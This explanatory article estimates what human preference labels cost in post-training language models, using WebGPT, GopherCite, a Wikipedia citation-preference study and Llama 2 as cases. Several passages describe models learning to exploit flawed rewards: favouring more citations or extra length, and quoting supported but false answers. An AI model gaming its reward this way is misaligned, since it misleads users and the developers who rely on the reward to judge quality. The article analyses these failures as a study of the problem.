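# Human preference annotation as a recurring cost in post-training large language models

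## What preference labels are and what a round of collection costs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of raw text, which is called pre-training. Post-training is everything they do to the model after that, and much of it relies on preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers pay people for these labels, and they pay again when they want the model to learn something new, when the model itself changes, or when they revise their idea of a good answer.

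Pre-training alone produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has no post-training, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which is post-trained, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

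The book sorts post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers, which mostly teaches it the format of a reply. Preference fine-tuning uses preference labels on pairs of answers to push the model towards qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or clarity. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems that a program can mark, such as those in mathematics, and reinforces the correct attempts. Developers ask for comparisons in preference fine-tuning because judging is easier than writing. A person can often pick the better of two poems without being able to write either.

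### One pair, from prompt to trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the annotator prefers. Lambert gives an example about the capital of France in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training. One answer is the single word "Paris". The other, which the annotator prefers, adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower.

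The pair doesn't show why the annotator chose one answer over the other. The annotator may have liked the extra facts or just the extra length, and Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that pass from labels into models. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, not correct, so a pair of wrong answers can still be useful.

The standard method for turning such pairs into a better model comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked several answers from OpenAI's own models. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. They then used reinforcement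 learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which helps explain why developers thought the labels were worth buying.

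The reward model rests on one formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function, σ, of the difference in scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.73. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. During training, the loss on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the larger loss produces a larger correction to the scores.

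The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, assumes that a single number can stand for how good an answer is. Lambert thinks that assumption fails in practice, because people's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the question is put, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. Developers use the model anyway, because a training algorithm can maximise a single score.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For a pair in which the annotator preferred A, training minimises

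loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B))])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, q is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, and β sets how tightly the training holds the model to the copy.

The formula has the same form as before, with β × log(p(A)/q(A)) replacing the score. Rafailov and colleagues derived this by working out which model would earn the most reward while staying close to the copy, then rearranging the equation to express the reward in terms of the model. This leaves one extra term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when B's reward is subtracted from A's. Before the first training step, p equals q, so the bracketed difference is zero and the implied probability that A wins is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied probability rises to about 0.53.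 Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest updates.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It reduces computing and engineering costs, but not the cost of labels, because somebody still has to compare the answers.

### The steps of an annotation campaign

A campaign begins with guidelines. Lambert describes them as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the buyer and the data vendor settle once they have a contract. Few have become public. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, but Lambert hosts a recovered copy. Examples can partly replace rules. In an early experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave the vendor Scale AI written instructions and about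 100 comparisons of their own.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test that measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and the ability to spot harmful answers. Buyers who need mathematicians or programmers have to book them weeks ahead, according to Lambert, and vendors favour large or famous customers.

Calibration means getting the annotators and the developer to read the guidelines the same way. Ouyang and colleagues ran an onboarding process and answered questions in a shared chat room. Lambert puts a typical small contract at around $500,000. Under such a contract, the data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

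Labelling formats vary. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and others an eight-point scale that forces a choice, though training usually reduces either to a plain win or loss. OpenAI had its contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons for one reading of the prompt, but those comparisons are closely related. When the researchers shuffled them into the training data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

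Discarding unreliable work can make usable labels much more expensive than the initial price suggests. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether the word "they" is singular or plural, a smaller task than judging two full answers. The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but this rose to $93.33 per 100 usable examples after the researchers discarded the work of unreliable participants, whom they still had to pay. Local students, at $68.75, initially seemed more expensive than the crowdworkers but cost less per usable example. Deciding whose work to discard is even harder with preference labels, because there is often no right answer to check against. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers agreed with Scale's labellers only 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on summaries, where guessing would have given 25 percent.

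Next the developer trains on the labels and evaluates the result. Both steps need to be ready before the data arrive, since Lambert warns that labels go stale if they don't fit an existing training pipeline. By the fourth or fifth week the model should be visibly better. Evaluation may require a second group of people. The 2019 researchers thought it "perilous" to judge a model with the same workforce that had labelled its training data, because the model could have picked up those labellers' quirks. Ouyang and colleagues used the same contractors for the training labels and the main evaluations, but as an initial check they also hired people who had labelled none of the training data. This second group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original contractors did.

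The last step is correction, which often means another round. The developer looks at where the model went wrong, rewrites the guidelines and sends out new pairs. Lambert reckons that millions of dollars' worth of such data is never used in a final model.

### What a round costs, and what starts again

These steps fit into a rough formula:

total cost = rounds × (set-up cost + examples × judgments per example × price per judgment)

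Set-up covers the guidelines, recruitment, testing and calibration. An example is one pair of answers, and several people may judge the same pair.

Suppose a company wants its model to cite sources and plans two rounds of collection. Each round has $40,000 in set-up costs and covers 5,000 pairs, with three people judging every pair at $4 a judgment. Labelling costs $60,000 a round, which brings the total to $100,000 a round and $200,000 for the project. If the company had to discard as large a share of the work as the pronoun researchers did, labelling would cost about $137,000 a round for the same number of usable judgments.

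Now the company wants the model to summarise court rulings as well. The citation labels are of little use for judging whether a summary has kept the point of law, so the company needs new guidelines, new pairs and probably lawyers to judge them. At a hypothetical $25 a judgment, the labelling cost rises to $375,000 a round, and the total for two rounds rises to $830,000. The company can reuse the contract template, the labelling interface and the training code, but these were the smaller part of the bill.

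Teams buy preference labels again for three reasons: a new skill, a new model, or a changed requirement. Each repeats different costs in the formula.

| Term | New skill | New model | Changed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | New guidelines and tests, often new annotators | Mostly carries over | New guidelines and calibration; annotators may stay |
| Examples | New prompts and answers | Old prompts, new answers | Old pairs may serve, with new labels |
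| Judgments per example | Unknown until a pilot | About as before | Depends on how clear the new rule is |
| Price per judgment | Depends on the expertise | About as before | About as before |

A new model needs new answers for annotators to compare because labels seem to work best on-policy, meaning on answers written by the model in training or a very recent version of it. Models differ in their writing and their mistakes, so a model learns less from a comparison between two answers it would never produce. The InstructGPT recipe lets researchers collect comparisons on the current best model, train a new reward model and repeat, but in practice most of the comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models. Lambert considers on-policy data important but admits that the need for it "is not well documented".

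Requirements can also change mid-project, as they did for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the answer, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content. The old labels can't be used to work out how a labeller would have answered the new questions. A change in priorities has a similar effect. The team told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A developer who wanted the training data to reflect the evaluation's priorities would have to pay to relabel at least the pairs where the two sets of priorities favour different answers.

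### Why disagreement costs money

Inter-annotator agreement is how often two people give the same label. The percentage alone overstates how well annotators agree, because two people choosing between two options by coin toss would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. If chance agreement is 50 percent, then 60 percent agreement gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20, which is not much better than chance.

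Agreement on preference labels is often modest. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening did not lead to higher agreement there. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80 percent for helpfulness (kappa 0.58) and 60 percent for summaries (kappa 0.21), even though they had the same instructions and every reason to take care. With only 50 comparisons, the true figure for summaries could lie anywhere from the mid-forties to the mid-seventies.

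A simplified calculation shows how this affects the cost. Suppose each pair has an answer that most people would prefer, and each annotator picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. Agreement of 72.6 percent then means that a single annotator picks that answer about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of three picks it about 93 percent of the time. At 60 percent agreement, a single annotator picks it about 72 percent of the time, a majority of three 81 percent, and a majority of five 87 percent. The company would therefore have to buy five judgments per pair at 60 percent agreement to get roughly the reliability of one judgment at 72.6 percent.

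Annotators disagree most on pairs where the answers are close, and some of that disagreement is a difference in taste that extra votes won't settle. Instead of collecting more votes per pair, a developer can leave the noise in and buy more pairs with one judgment each. Both options increase the total number of judgments the developer has to buy.

### What a judgment costs in 2026

The most direct public figure comes from Lambert's textbook, which as of 2026 puts one piece of human preference data at about $1 or higher, sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a frontier language model costs less than one cent by the same account. Banerjee and colleagues use a figure near the low end for human data, $1.30 for labour only, in their cost comparison. Simpler labels, such as sentiment, can be cheaper because they take much less time than comparing two long answers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based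 Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of about £0.41 per example including platform fees, with three people labelling each one, or roughly 14 pence a judgment.

Another way to estimate the price of a comparison is to multiply hourly pay by the time it takes. The annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for one plain comparison, on a task the researchers considered difficult. Pay figures come mostly from job adverts. Built In, a technology careers site, lists generalist rates at several labelling companies. CBS News, in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, reports rates at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, and PYMNTS, in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relays expert rates from Bloomberg. At seven minutes a comparison, these rates give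 the following prices per comparison.

| Work | Advertised hourly pay | Pay for 419 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, Outlier (Built In) | up to $15 | $1.75 |
| Generalist, DataAnnotation (Built In) | from $20 | $2.33 |
| Generalist, Mercor (CBS News) | $50 | $5.82 |
| Average job, Mercor (CBS News) | $105 | $12.22 |
| Condensed matter physicist (PYMNTS) | $170 | $19.79 |
| Psychiatry expert, Mercor (CBS News) | up to $350 | $40.74 |
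| Civil rights attorney (PYMNTS) | up to $400 | $46.56 |

That suggests about $2 to $6 for a generalist's judgment and about $4 to $47 for an expert's. The low end for experts is based on Built In, which also lists physicists at $30 to $50 an hour. These figures assume that each comparison takes about seven minutes. A one-minute comparison costs a seventh as much at the same hourly rate, so the length of the answers can matter as much as who reads them. The figures also exclude the vendor's margin and any work the developer throws away.

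The public data on annotation costs are poor. Job adverts show what a platform offers workers, not what they end up earning or what the developer pays the platform. Many of the expert jobs involve writing test cases or critiques as well as comparing answers. CBS News notes that the postings typically don't name the AI developer and that workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in early 2026, within a range from $12 to over $200, but Mercor publishes these figures for people it is trying to recruit. Advertised rates vary widely even for the same kind of work. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally for 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance the gap was 12.5-fold, from $24 an hour to $300.

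## Citing sources: WebGPT, GopherCite and a 2026 study of where to cite

Since 2021, several teams have paid people to judge how well language models cite their sources, and each team bought mostly new labels. One reason is that "citing well" covers three separate questions. If an answer says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and opened in 1889, a team can ask whether the answer cites a source, whether the source gives the year 1889, and whether the reader wants a citation for the year or for the city.

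A program can find a reference and check that the page exists, but a person or a model has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim. Whether a citation is welcome depends on the reader, and few people need a reference for the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Labels that answer one of these questions may not help with the others, since an answer can cite a real page that gives a different year from the one claimed, or carefully document something nobody doubted.

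OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite predate ChatGPT, but their papers describe the human work in unusual detail. A February 2026 study examined where readers want citations.

### WebGPT: browsing, quoting and comparing

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Quoting saved the passage along with the page's title and domain name. Once the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer that cited them by number.

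GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors used a graphical version of the same browser to answer questions, mostly from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum for simple explanations. OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, in which contractors judged two answers to the same question. It used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the reward model and the other 5,500 only for evaluation.

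A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrations and 3,590 hours of comparisons. At $20 an hour, the starting rate DataAnnotation now advertises to generalists, all that time would cost about $103,000 before any vendor's margin, with each comparison costing $3.33. The price today might well be higher, because most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree.

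OpenAI found ten of its contractors through Upwork and 46 through the data vendor Surge AI. Five people supplied about half of the data, so the reward model largely learned their preferences. At the average pace, each of the five would have worked around 500 hours. Candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers did about 100 comparisons themselves as a check. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74 percent of the time and with one another 73 percent of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. InstructGPT's labellers had agreed at almost the same rate.

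The comparisons were slow because the full procedure had seven steps. The contractor read the question, read the first answer and its sources, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the sources supported it. The contractor then repeated this for the second answer, compared the two on several qualities, and gave an overall rating. For most of the project, contractors could skip everything except the overall rating in nine out of ten comparisons.

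Training used only that overall rating, and the researchers treated "much better" and "better" as the same rating. Teaching the reward model to predict some of the other annotations too didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The overall rating combines support with usefulness and coherence, so a later project that wanted to know only whether a source backed a claim couldn't get that from the training labels.

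The guidelines required contractors to consider unsupported information before asking whether the answer had addressed the question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Contractors didn't do independent research to check whether claims were true. Nakano and colleagues argued that people can judge support more accurately and consistently than truth. They also recognised that judging support can encourage the model to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even when those references give a one-sided picture of the evidence.

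The best WebGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward-model score. Evaluators preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56 percent of the time. Imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50 percent, so the comparisons seem to have helped. Evaluators also preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68 percent of the time, which is more direct evidence of this.

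Evaluators also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. For this test, the team removed the citations from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed guidelines. The 69 percent therefore reflects only the text of the answers, not the citations.

Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percent. Doubling it again, from 16,000 to 32,000, would have taken about 2,670 more hours of work.

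### GopherCite: one claim and one quotation

DeepMind was already developing its own system when OpenAI published WebGPT. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes this system, GopherCite, built from DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A program sends the question to Google Search and gives the model text from the resulting pages, so the model doesn't browse.

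Each GopherCite answer contains a claim, the title of a document, and a passage quoted from that document, in a fixed format with punctuation marks that let a program separate the parts. While the model is writing the quotation, the program allows only words that continue a passage in the retrieved text. Raters therefore don't have to check whether the quotation is genuine, only whether it supports the claim, and they read one passage instead of a whole web page.

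Raters saw two answers to a question and marked whether each was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred. One test question asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying that the Castleford Tigers play there. Raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported, presumably because the quotation mentions neither the county nor the river.

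The researchers needed examples in this format before they could train anything. They first tried converting Natural Questions, a set of search queries for which annotators had marked answers and supporting passages on Wikipedia. Models trained on the converted examples performed poorly, and their answers lacked variety. So the team showed Gopher a few worked examples, had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers, and asked contractors to rate them. About 5,000 answers that the contractors marked as both plausible and supported became the first training set. This method avoided the need for demonstrations like those OpenAI had paid people to produce, which took 15 minutes each, but people still had to judge the candidates.

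To find suitable raters, the researchers first gave 100 people the same 20 comparisons and kept those who agreed with the researchers' own ratings at least 85 percent of the time. Only 24 passed, so the team had paid for about 2,000 judgments to find them. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113. Approved raters still had to pass a short attention check when they joined a new experiment.

Then the researchers collected ratings, trained new models on them, had those models write new answers, and sent these out for rating. They went through this loop four times for questions with short factual answers, and two more times to extend the system to ELI5 questions, which call for an explanation. The older ratings stayed in the training data, but they weren't enough for a newer model or a different kind of question, so each loop added more.

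The reward model's final training set contained 33,242 comparisons. The project's own raters judged 27,425 of them, including 5,338 on ELI5 questions, and almost all the rest of their comparisons were on short-answer questions. These figures count each comparison once, after majority voting. If three raters judged each of the 27,425 comparisons, as they did when this pool of raters evaluated the finished models, the project paid for about 82,000 judgments.

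The researchers made the remaining 5,817 comparisons from FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking dataset in which people had labeled claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia passages. For example, they could turn a supported claim into the question "Is it true that...?" and pair the answer "yes" with the answer "no", giving both the same quotation. The original label then determined which answer was better. Other pairs compared a real quotation with a randomly chosen sentence. When the researchers rated 50 of the converted comparisons themselves, they agreed with the automatic labels 87 percent of the time. This small check measured whether the labels were right rather than how much they improved the model, but it shows that labels made for another project can be reused if they were made to answer the same question.

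On 115 test questions from Natural Questions, raters found GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported 80 percent of the time, compared with 83.5 percent for the dataset's own human answers. On 121 ELI5 questions, GopherCite scored 67 percent. With so few questions, the margins of error are about six or seven percentage points.

GopherCite did better when it could decline to answer. The researchers set a minimum reward-model score, below which the system replied "I don't know". When it abstained on about a third of questions, the share of its answers that were good rose to 90 percent on Natural Questions and 80 percent on ELI5. The researchers thus used the same labels to train the model, pick the best of many candidate answers, and decide when the system should abstain.

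A supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's advertising slogan. Raters marked this answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59.3 percent of answers from one version of GopherCite were plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent were both truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that pages stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings are hard to find, so the true answer is hard to support with a quotation.

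The GopherCite researchers' usual rating questions couldn't measure whether a claim was true, so they wrote new guidelines for TruthfulQA. Raters judged the claim by itself against a list of correct and incorrect answers. The researchers wrote another set of instructions for comparing GopherCite with Reddit posts, leaving out the question about support because the posts didn't separate a claim from its evidence. In total, they used three rating procedures for GopherCite.

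### Where readers want a citation

WebGPT's guidelines discouraged unsupported claims, and GopherCite attached a quotation to every answer it gave, but neither project studied which statements readers most want supported. Ando and Harada (2026) ran a new annotation campaign on that question in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They argue that too few citations leave readers unable to check an answer, while too many make it tiresome to read.

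They took 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia that editors had tagged as having some problem, and sorted them into eight categories with 750 sentences each:

- missing information, such as an unnamed person or date
- errors copied from a source
- doubtful claims
- vague wording
- a one-sided point of view
- medical content
- jargon
- unclear text

They then made 3,000 pairs, each with two sentences from different categories, and asked people which sentence should have a citation.

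402 people took part, and each pair received one judgment. Two items in each batch appeared twice, and the researchers kept a person's work only if both answers matched. They paid the people who failed this check and sent the pairs to someone else. They also removed 404 pairs in which at least one item wasn't a proper sentence, which left 2,596.

People wanted citations for medical content most. They chose the medical sentence over the vague one 75.9 percent of the time and over the unclear one 66.3 percent. Many other comparisons were close to even, such as missing information against copied errors, at 50.5 to 49.5 percent. Each combination of categories had only around 90 usable pairs, so small differences mean little.

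Ando and Harada gave the same pairs to eleven language models, the newest from 2025. The models' choices matched the human ones 50.0 to 62.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. Models were especially likely to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "Citation needed". People chose such a sentence 58.7 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama 70B chose it 74.8 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the models had learned Wikipedia's conventions in pre-training. The difference was reversed for sentences containing numbers, which people chose 61.9 percent of the time and one of the Mistral models chose 48.0 percent of the time.

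The study also reports that models neglect sentences containing people's names. Llama 70B chose them 41.3 percent of the time. But humans chose them only 51.7 percent of the time, so these data don't show that people strongly want citations on such sentences.

Next the researchers trained five models on about 1,200 of the pairs using direct preference optimization, and tested them on 1,288 others. The 11.8 percent improvement they report in their introduction is the relative increase in agreement with human choices for Llama 1B, the smallest model, which had started at chance. The table below applies each reported percentage change to the model's agreement on the full set of pairs, so the last column is approximate.

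| Model | Agreement before training | Relative change | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50.0% | +11.8% | about 56% |
| Llama 3B | 56.3% | +9.1% | about 61% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | +9.7% | about 65% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | −0.2% | about 57% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | −1.6% | about 61% |

The headline figure is therefore a gain of about six percentage points, which brought Llama 1B roughly level with Llama 3B without any training. The average relative gain across the five models was 5.76 percent. A test of this size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, so the two small declines could be chance. The other three models' gains exceed that margin and are respectable for about 1,200 single judgments.

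It's hard to say how much room for improvement was left, because no pair had a second judgment. If two annotators would agree on 60 percent of these pairs, each would pick the more popular sentence only about 72 percent of the time. Even a model that always picked the more popular sentence would then match only about 72 percent of the labels, so 65 percent would be a fairly good score. If annotators would agree on 80 percent of the pairs, 65 percent would be a poor score.

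The test also has the model choose between two isolated Wikipedia sentences. Matching people's choices between ready-made sentences is only indirect evidence that training improves where the model puts citations in its own answers, which is what a developer would want to know.

### Why general preference labels are a poor substitute

A developer may still need a special campaign to collect preference labels for answers with citations, despite the large collections of labels that already exist. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, searched for datasets in which people had chosen between such answers and found only two that met their requirements. Many datasets that should have contained citations had none. Paying people to label those answers again wouldn't help, since there are no citations to judge.

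When answers do have citations, an overall vote may reward the number of citations more than their quality. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes on answers from models with web search and found that answers with more citations tended to win. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model trained on such votes would probably learn to favour citations without learning to tell which ones are useful.

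Researchers seem to be more careful readers. *SciArena* (2025) had them compare answers to scientific questions, and they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the text. The number of citations mattered much less to them than to *Search Arena* users. The two projects also used different questions and models, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, adjusting for factors including the length and content of the answers. The probability that people preferred an answer rose by 1.8 percentage points with a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of its sources, and fell by 3.5 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in its total number of citations. A second dataset, ResearchQA, showed the same pattern. People there also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match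 the reference list, but only 169 comparisons met the researchers' criteria. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the citations caused the preferences.

They recommend giving annotators clear criteria for citations and tools that bring up the relevant passages in a source. Otherwise, even experts may fall back on quick impressions. These add to the set-up cost of a campaign, and checking sources makes each judgment take longer.

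Newer systems still sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claim. It cites a benchmark of the second problem, on which accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an audit that classified about 11 percent of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. These tests used different systems and definitions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

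### What each project could reuse

The three campaigns overlap in their subject and very little in what they asked people to do.

| | WebGPT | GopherCite | Ando and Harada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators compared | Two answers, each with its own references | Two claims, each with one quotation | Two Wikipedia sentences |
| Label used | Better, worse or equal overall | Plausible, supported, preferred | Which sentence should have a citation |
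| Comparisons | 21,548 | 27,425 new and 5,817 converted | 2,596 after filtering |
| Existing human material | Questions from ELI5 and elsewhere | Published question sets and FEVER labels | Wikipedia editors' tags |

GopherCite's developers did not build on WebGPT's labels because the two projects overlapped in time. The answer format would have been an obstacle even if WebGPT had finished earlier. A WebGPT answer could combine several claims and sources, and its label applied to the whole answer. GopherCite's developers needed to know whether the single quotation in each of their answers was sufficient. To reuse WebGPT's data, someone would have had to divide up its answers and judge the parts.

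The criteria also differed, even where both projects used the word "supported". WebGPT's contractors could accept common knowledge as supported without a reference. GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if its quotation was irrelevant, however well known the fact. An uncited statement that Paris is in France would pass under WebGPT's guidelines, but the same statement with a quotation about Lyon would fail under GopherCite's. Merging the two sets of labels would have trained a reward model on contradictory criteria.

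GopherCite's researchers used the last two loops to collect thousands more comparisons of long answers, because most of their earlier comparisons were about short ones. Many answers to short factual questions are a name or a date that appears word for word in the source, whereas an ELI5 answer is an explanation, and the quotation has to support all of it.

WebGPT and GopherCite could not have given Ando and Harada the data they needed, because a label marking that a quotation supports a claim doesn't show whether anyone wanted the quotation. Ando and Harada's 2,596 judgments can't be used to teach a model whether a source is good, because their annotators weren't judging sources.

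Most of what carried over between projects was material other than the labels, such as prompts and software. WebGPT and GopherCite both used ELI5 questions, commercial search engines and existing language models, and trained reward models in much the same way. All three projects reused text that other people had written or sorted. This material was useful, but annotators still had to be paid for their hours of judgment.

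The three questions also differ in how long their labels should last. Whether a passage supports a claim doesn't depend on which model wrote the claim, which is probably why DeepMind could use four-year-old FEVER labels. A preference between two whole answers is more closely tied to the models that wrote them. What readers want may change with the product and its audience, and a company that sells to doctors can't assume that they want citations in the same places as people paid to compare Wikipedia sentences. A developer who collects these judgments separately will have less to replace when one requirement changes, but collecting them this way costs more at the start, as WebGPT's ten-minute comparisons show.

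Checking that a citation is present and correctly formed requires almost no human labels. GopherCite's developers used a program to check for missing claims, wrong titles and inexact quotations, and lowered the model's reward when it found one. Later work extends this approach with CAPE, a method that runs written citation rules as code, and with automatic citation rewards that are also meant to measure whether sources support the claims.

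## Llama and HelpSteer: new labels for new models and new domains

Developers of general-purpose chat models buy preference labels on a much larger scale than WebGPT or GopherCite did, but few publish the details. Two of the fullest public records come from Meta, which described its collection for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and NVIDIA, which has released three generations of its HelpSteer dataset. Meta kept buying labels largely because its models kept changing. NVIDIA wanted better labels and, later, labels for types of tasks missing from its earlier datasets.

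### Llama 2: 14 weekly batches

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its chat model, Llama 2-Chat. That is about 66 times as many as OpenAI collected for WebGPT. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. More than half of the total came from the final four batches.

Annotators wrote a prompt, then chose between answers from two variants of the model. They also recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta collected labels for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines, and trained a reward model for each. For example, clear instructions for making a bomb could score well on helpfulness but should score badly on safety.

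As the batches grew, annotators also had more to read for each comparison. A conversation and one answer averaged 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch and 1,008 in the last. Meta had asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move to harder ones as the model improved.

In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert estimated from outside the company that Meta paid about $8 million for these labels. He first estimated about $20 million, but had overlooked that each prompt covered around four turns of conversation. The lower figure comes to $5.64 per comparison, near the top of the $2 to $6 range for a generalist's seven-minute judgment at recently advertised pay.

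Meta spent less on written answers. It stopped buying them at 27,540, after checking 180 examples and finding that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. The researchers concluded that they could shift more human effort to comparisons.

The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons because each round of training changed the answers that the reward model had to score. They warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is never trained on the new kind of answer, so before each new round of tuning they collected comparisons on answers from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat. They trained five versions in all.

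### How a reward model falls behind

Suppose an early model gives two explanations of why the sky is blue: the sky reflects the sea, and air scatters blue sunlight more than red. Annotators prefer the second. After training on many pairs like this, the reward model might give a high score to any answer that mentions scattering. If it scores these two answers at −1 and 2, the difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 that a person would choose the correct one.

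A stronger model mentions scattering every time. Suppose one of its answers correctly states that blue light scatters more, and another states that red light does. The old reward model might score them at 2.0 and 2.1, which gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.52. It can still rank the old pairs, but it was not trained to tell these two apart. Reinforcement learning would then favour other features that raise the score, such as extra length.

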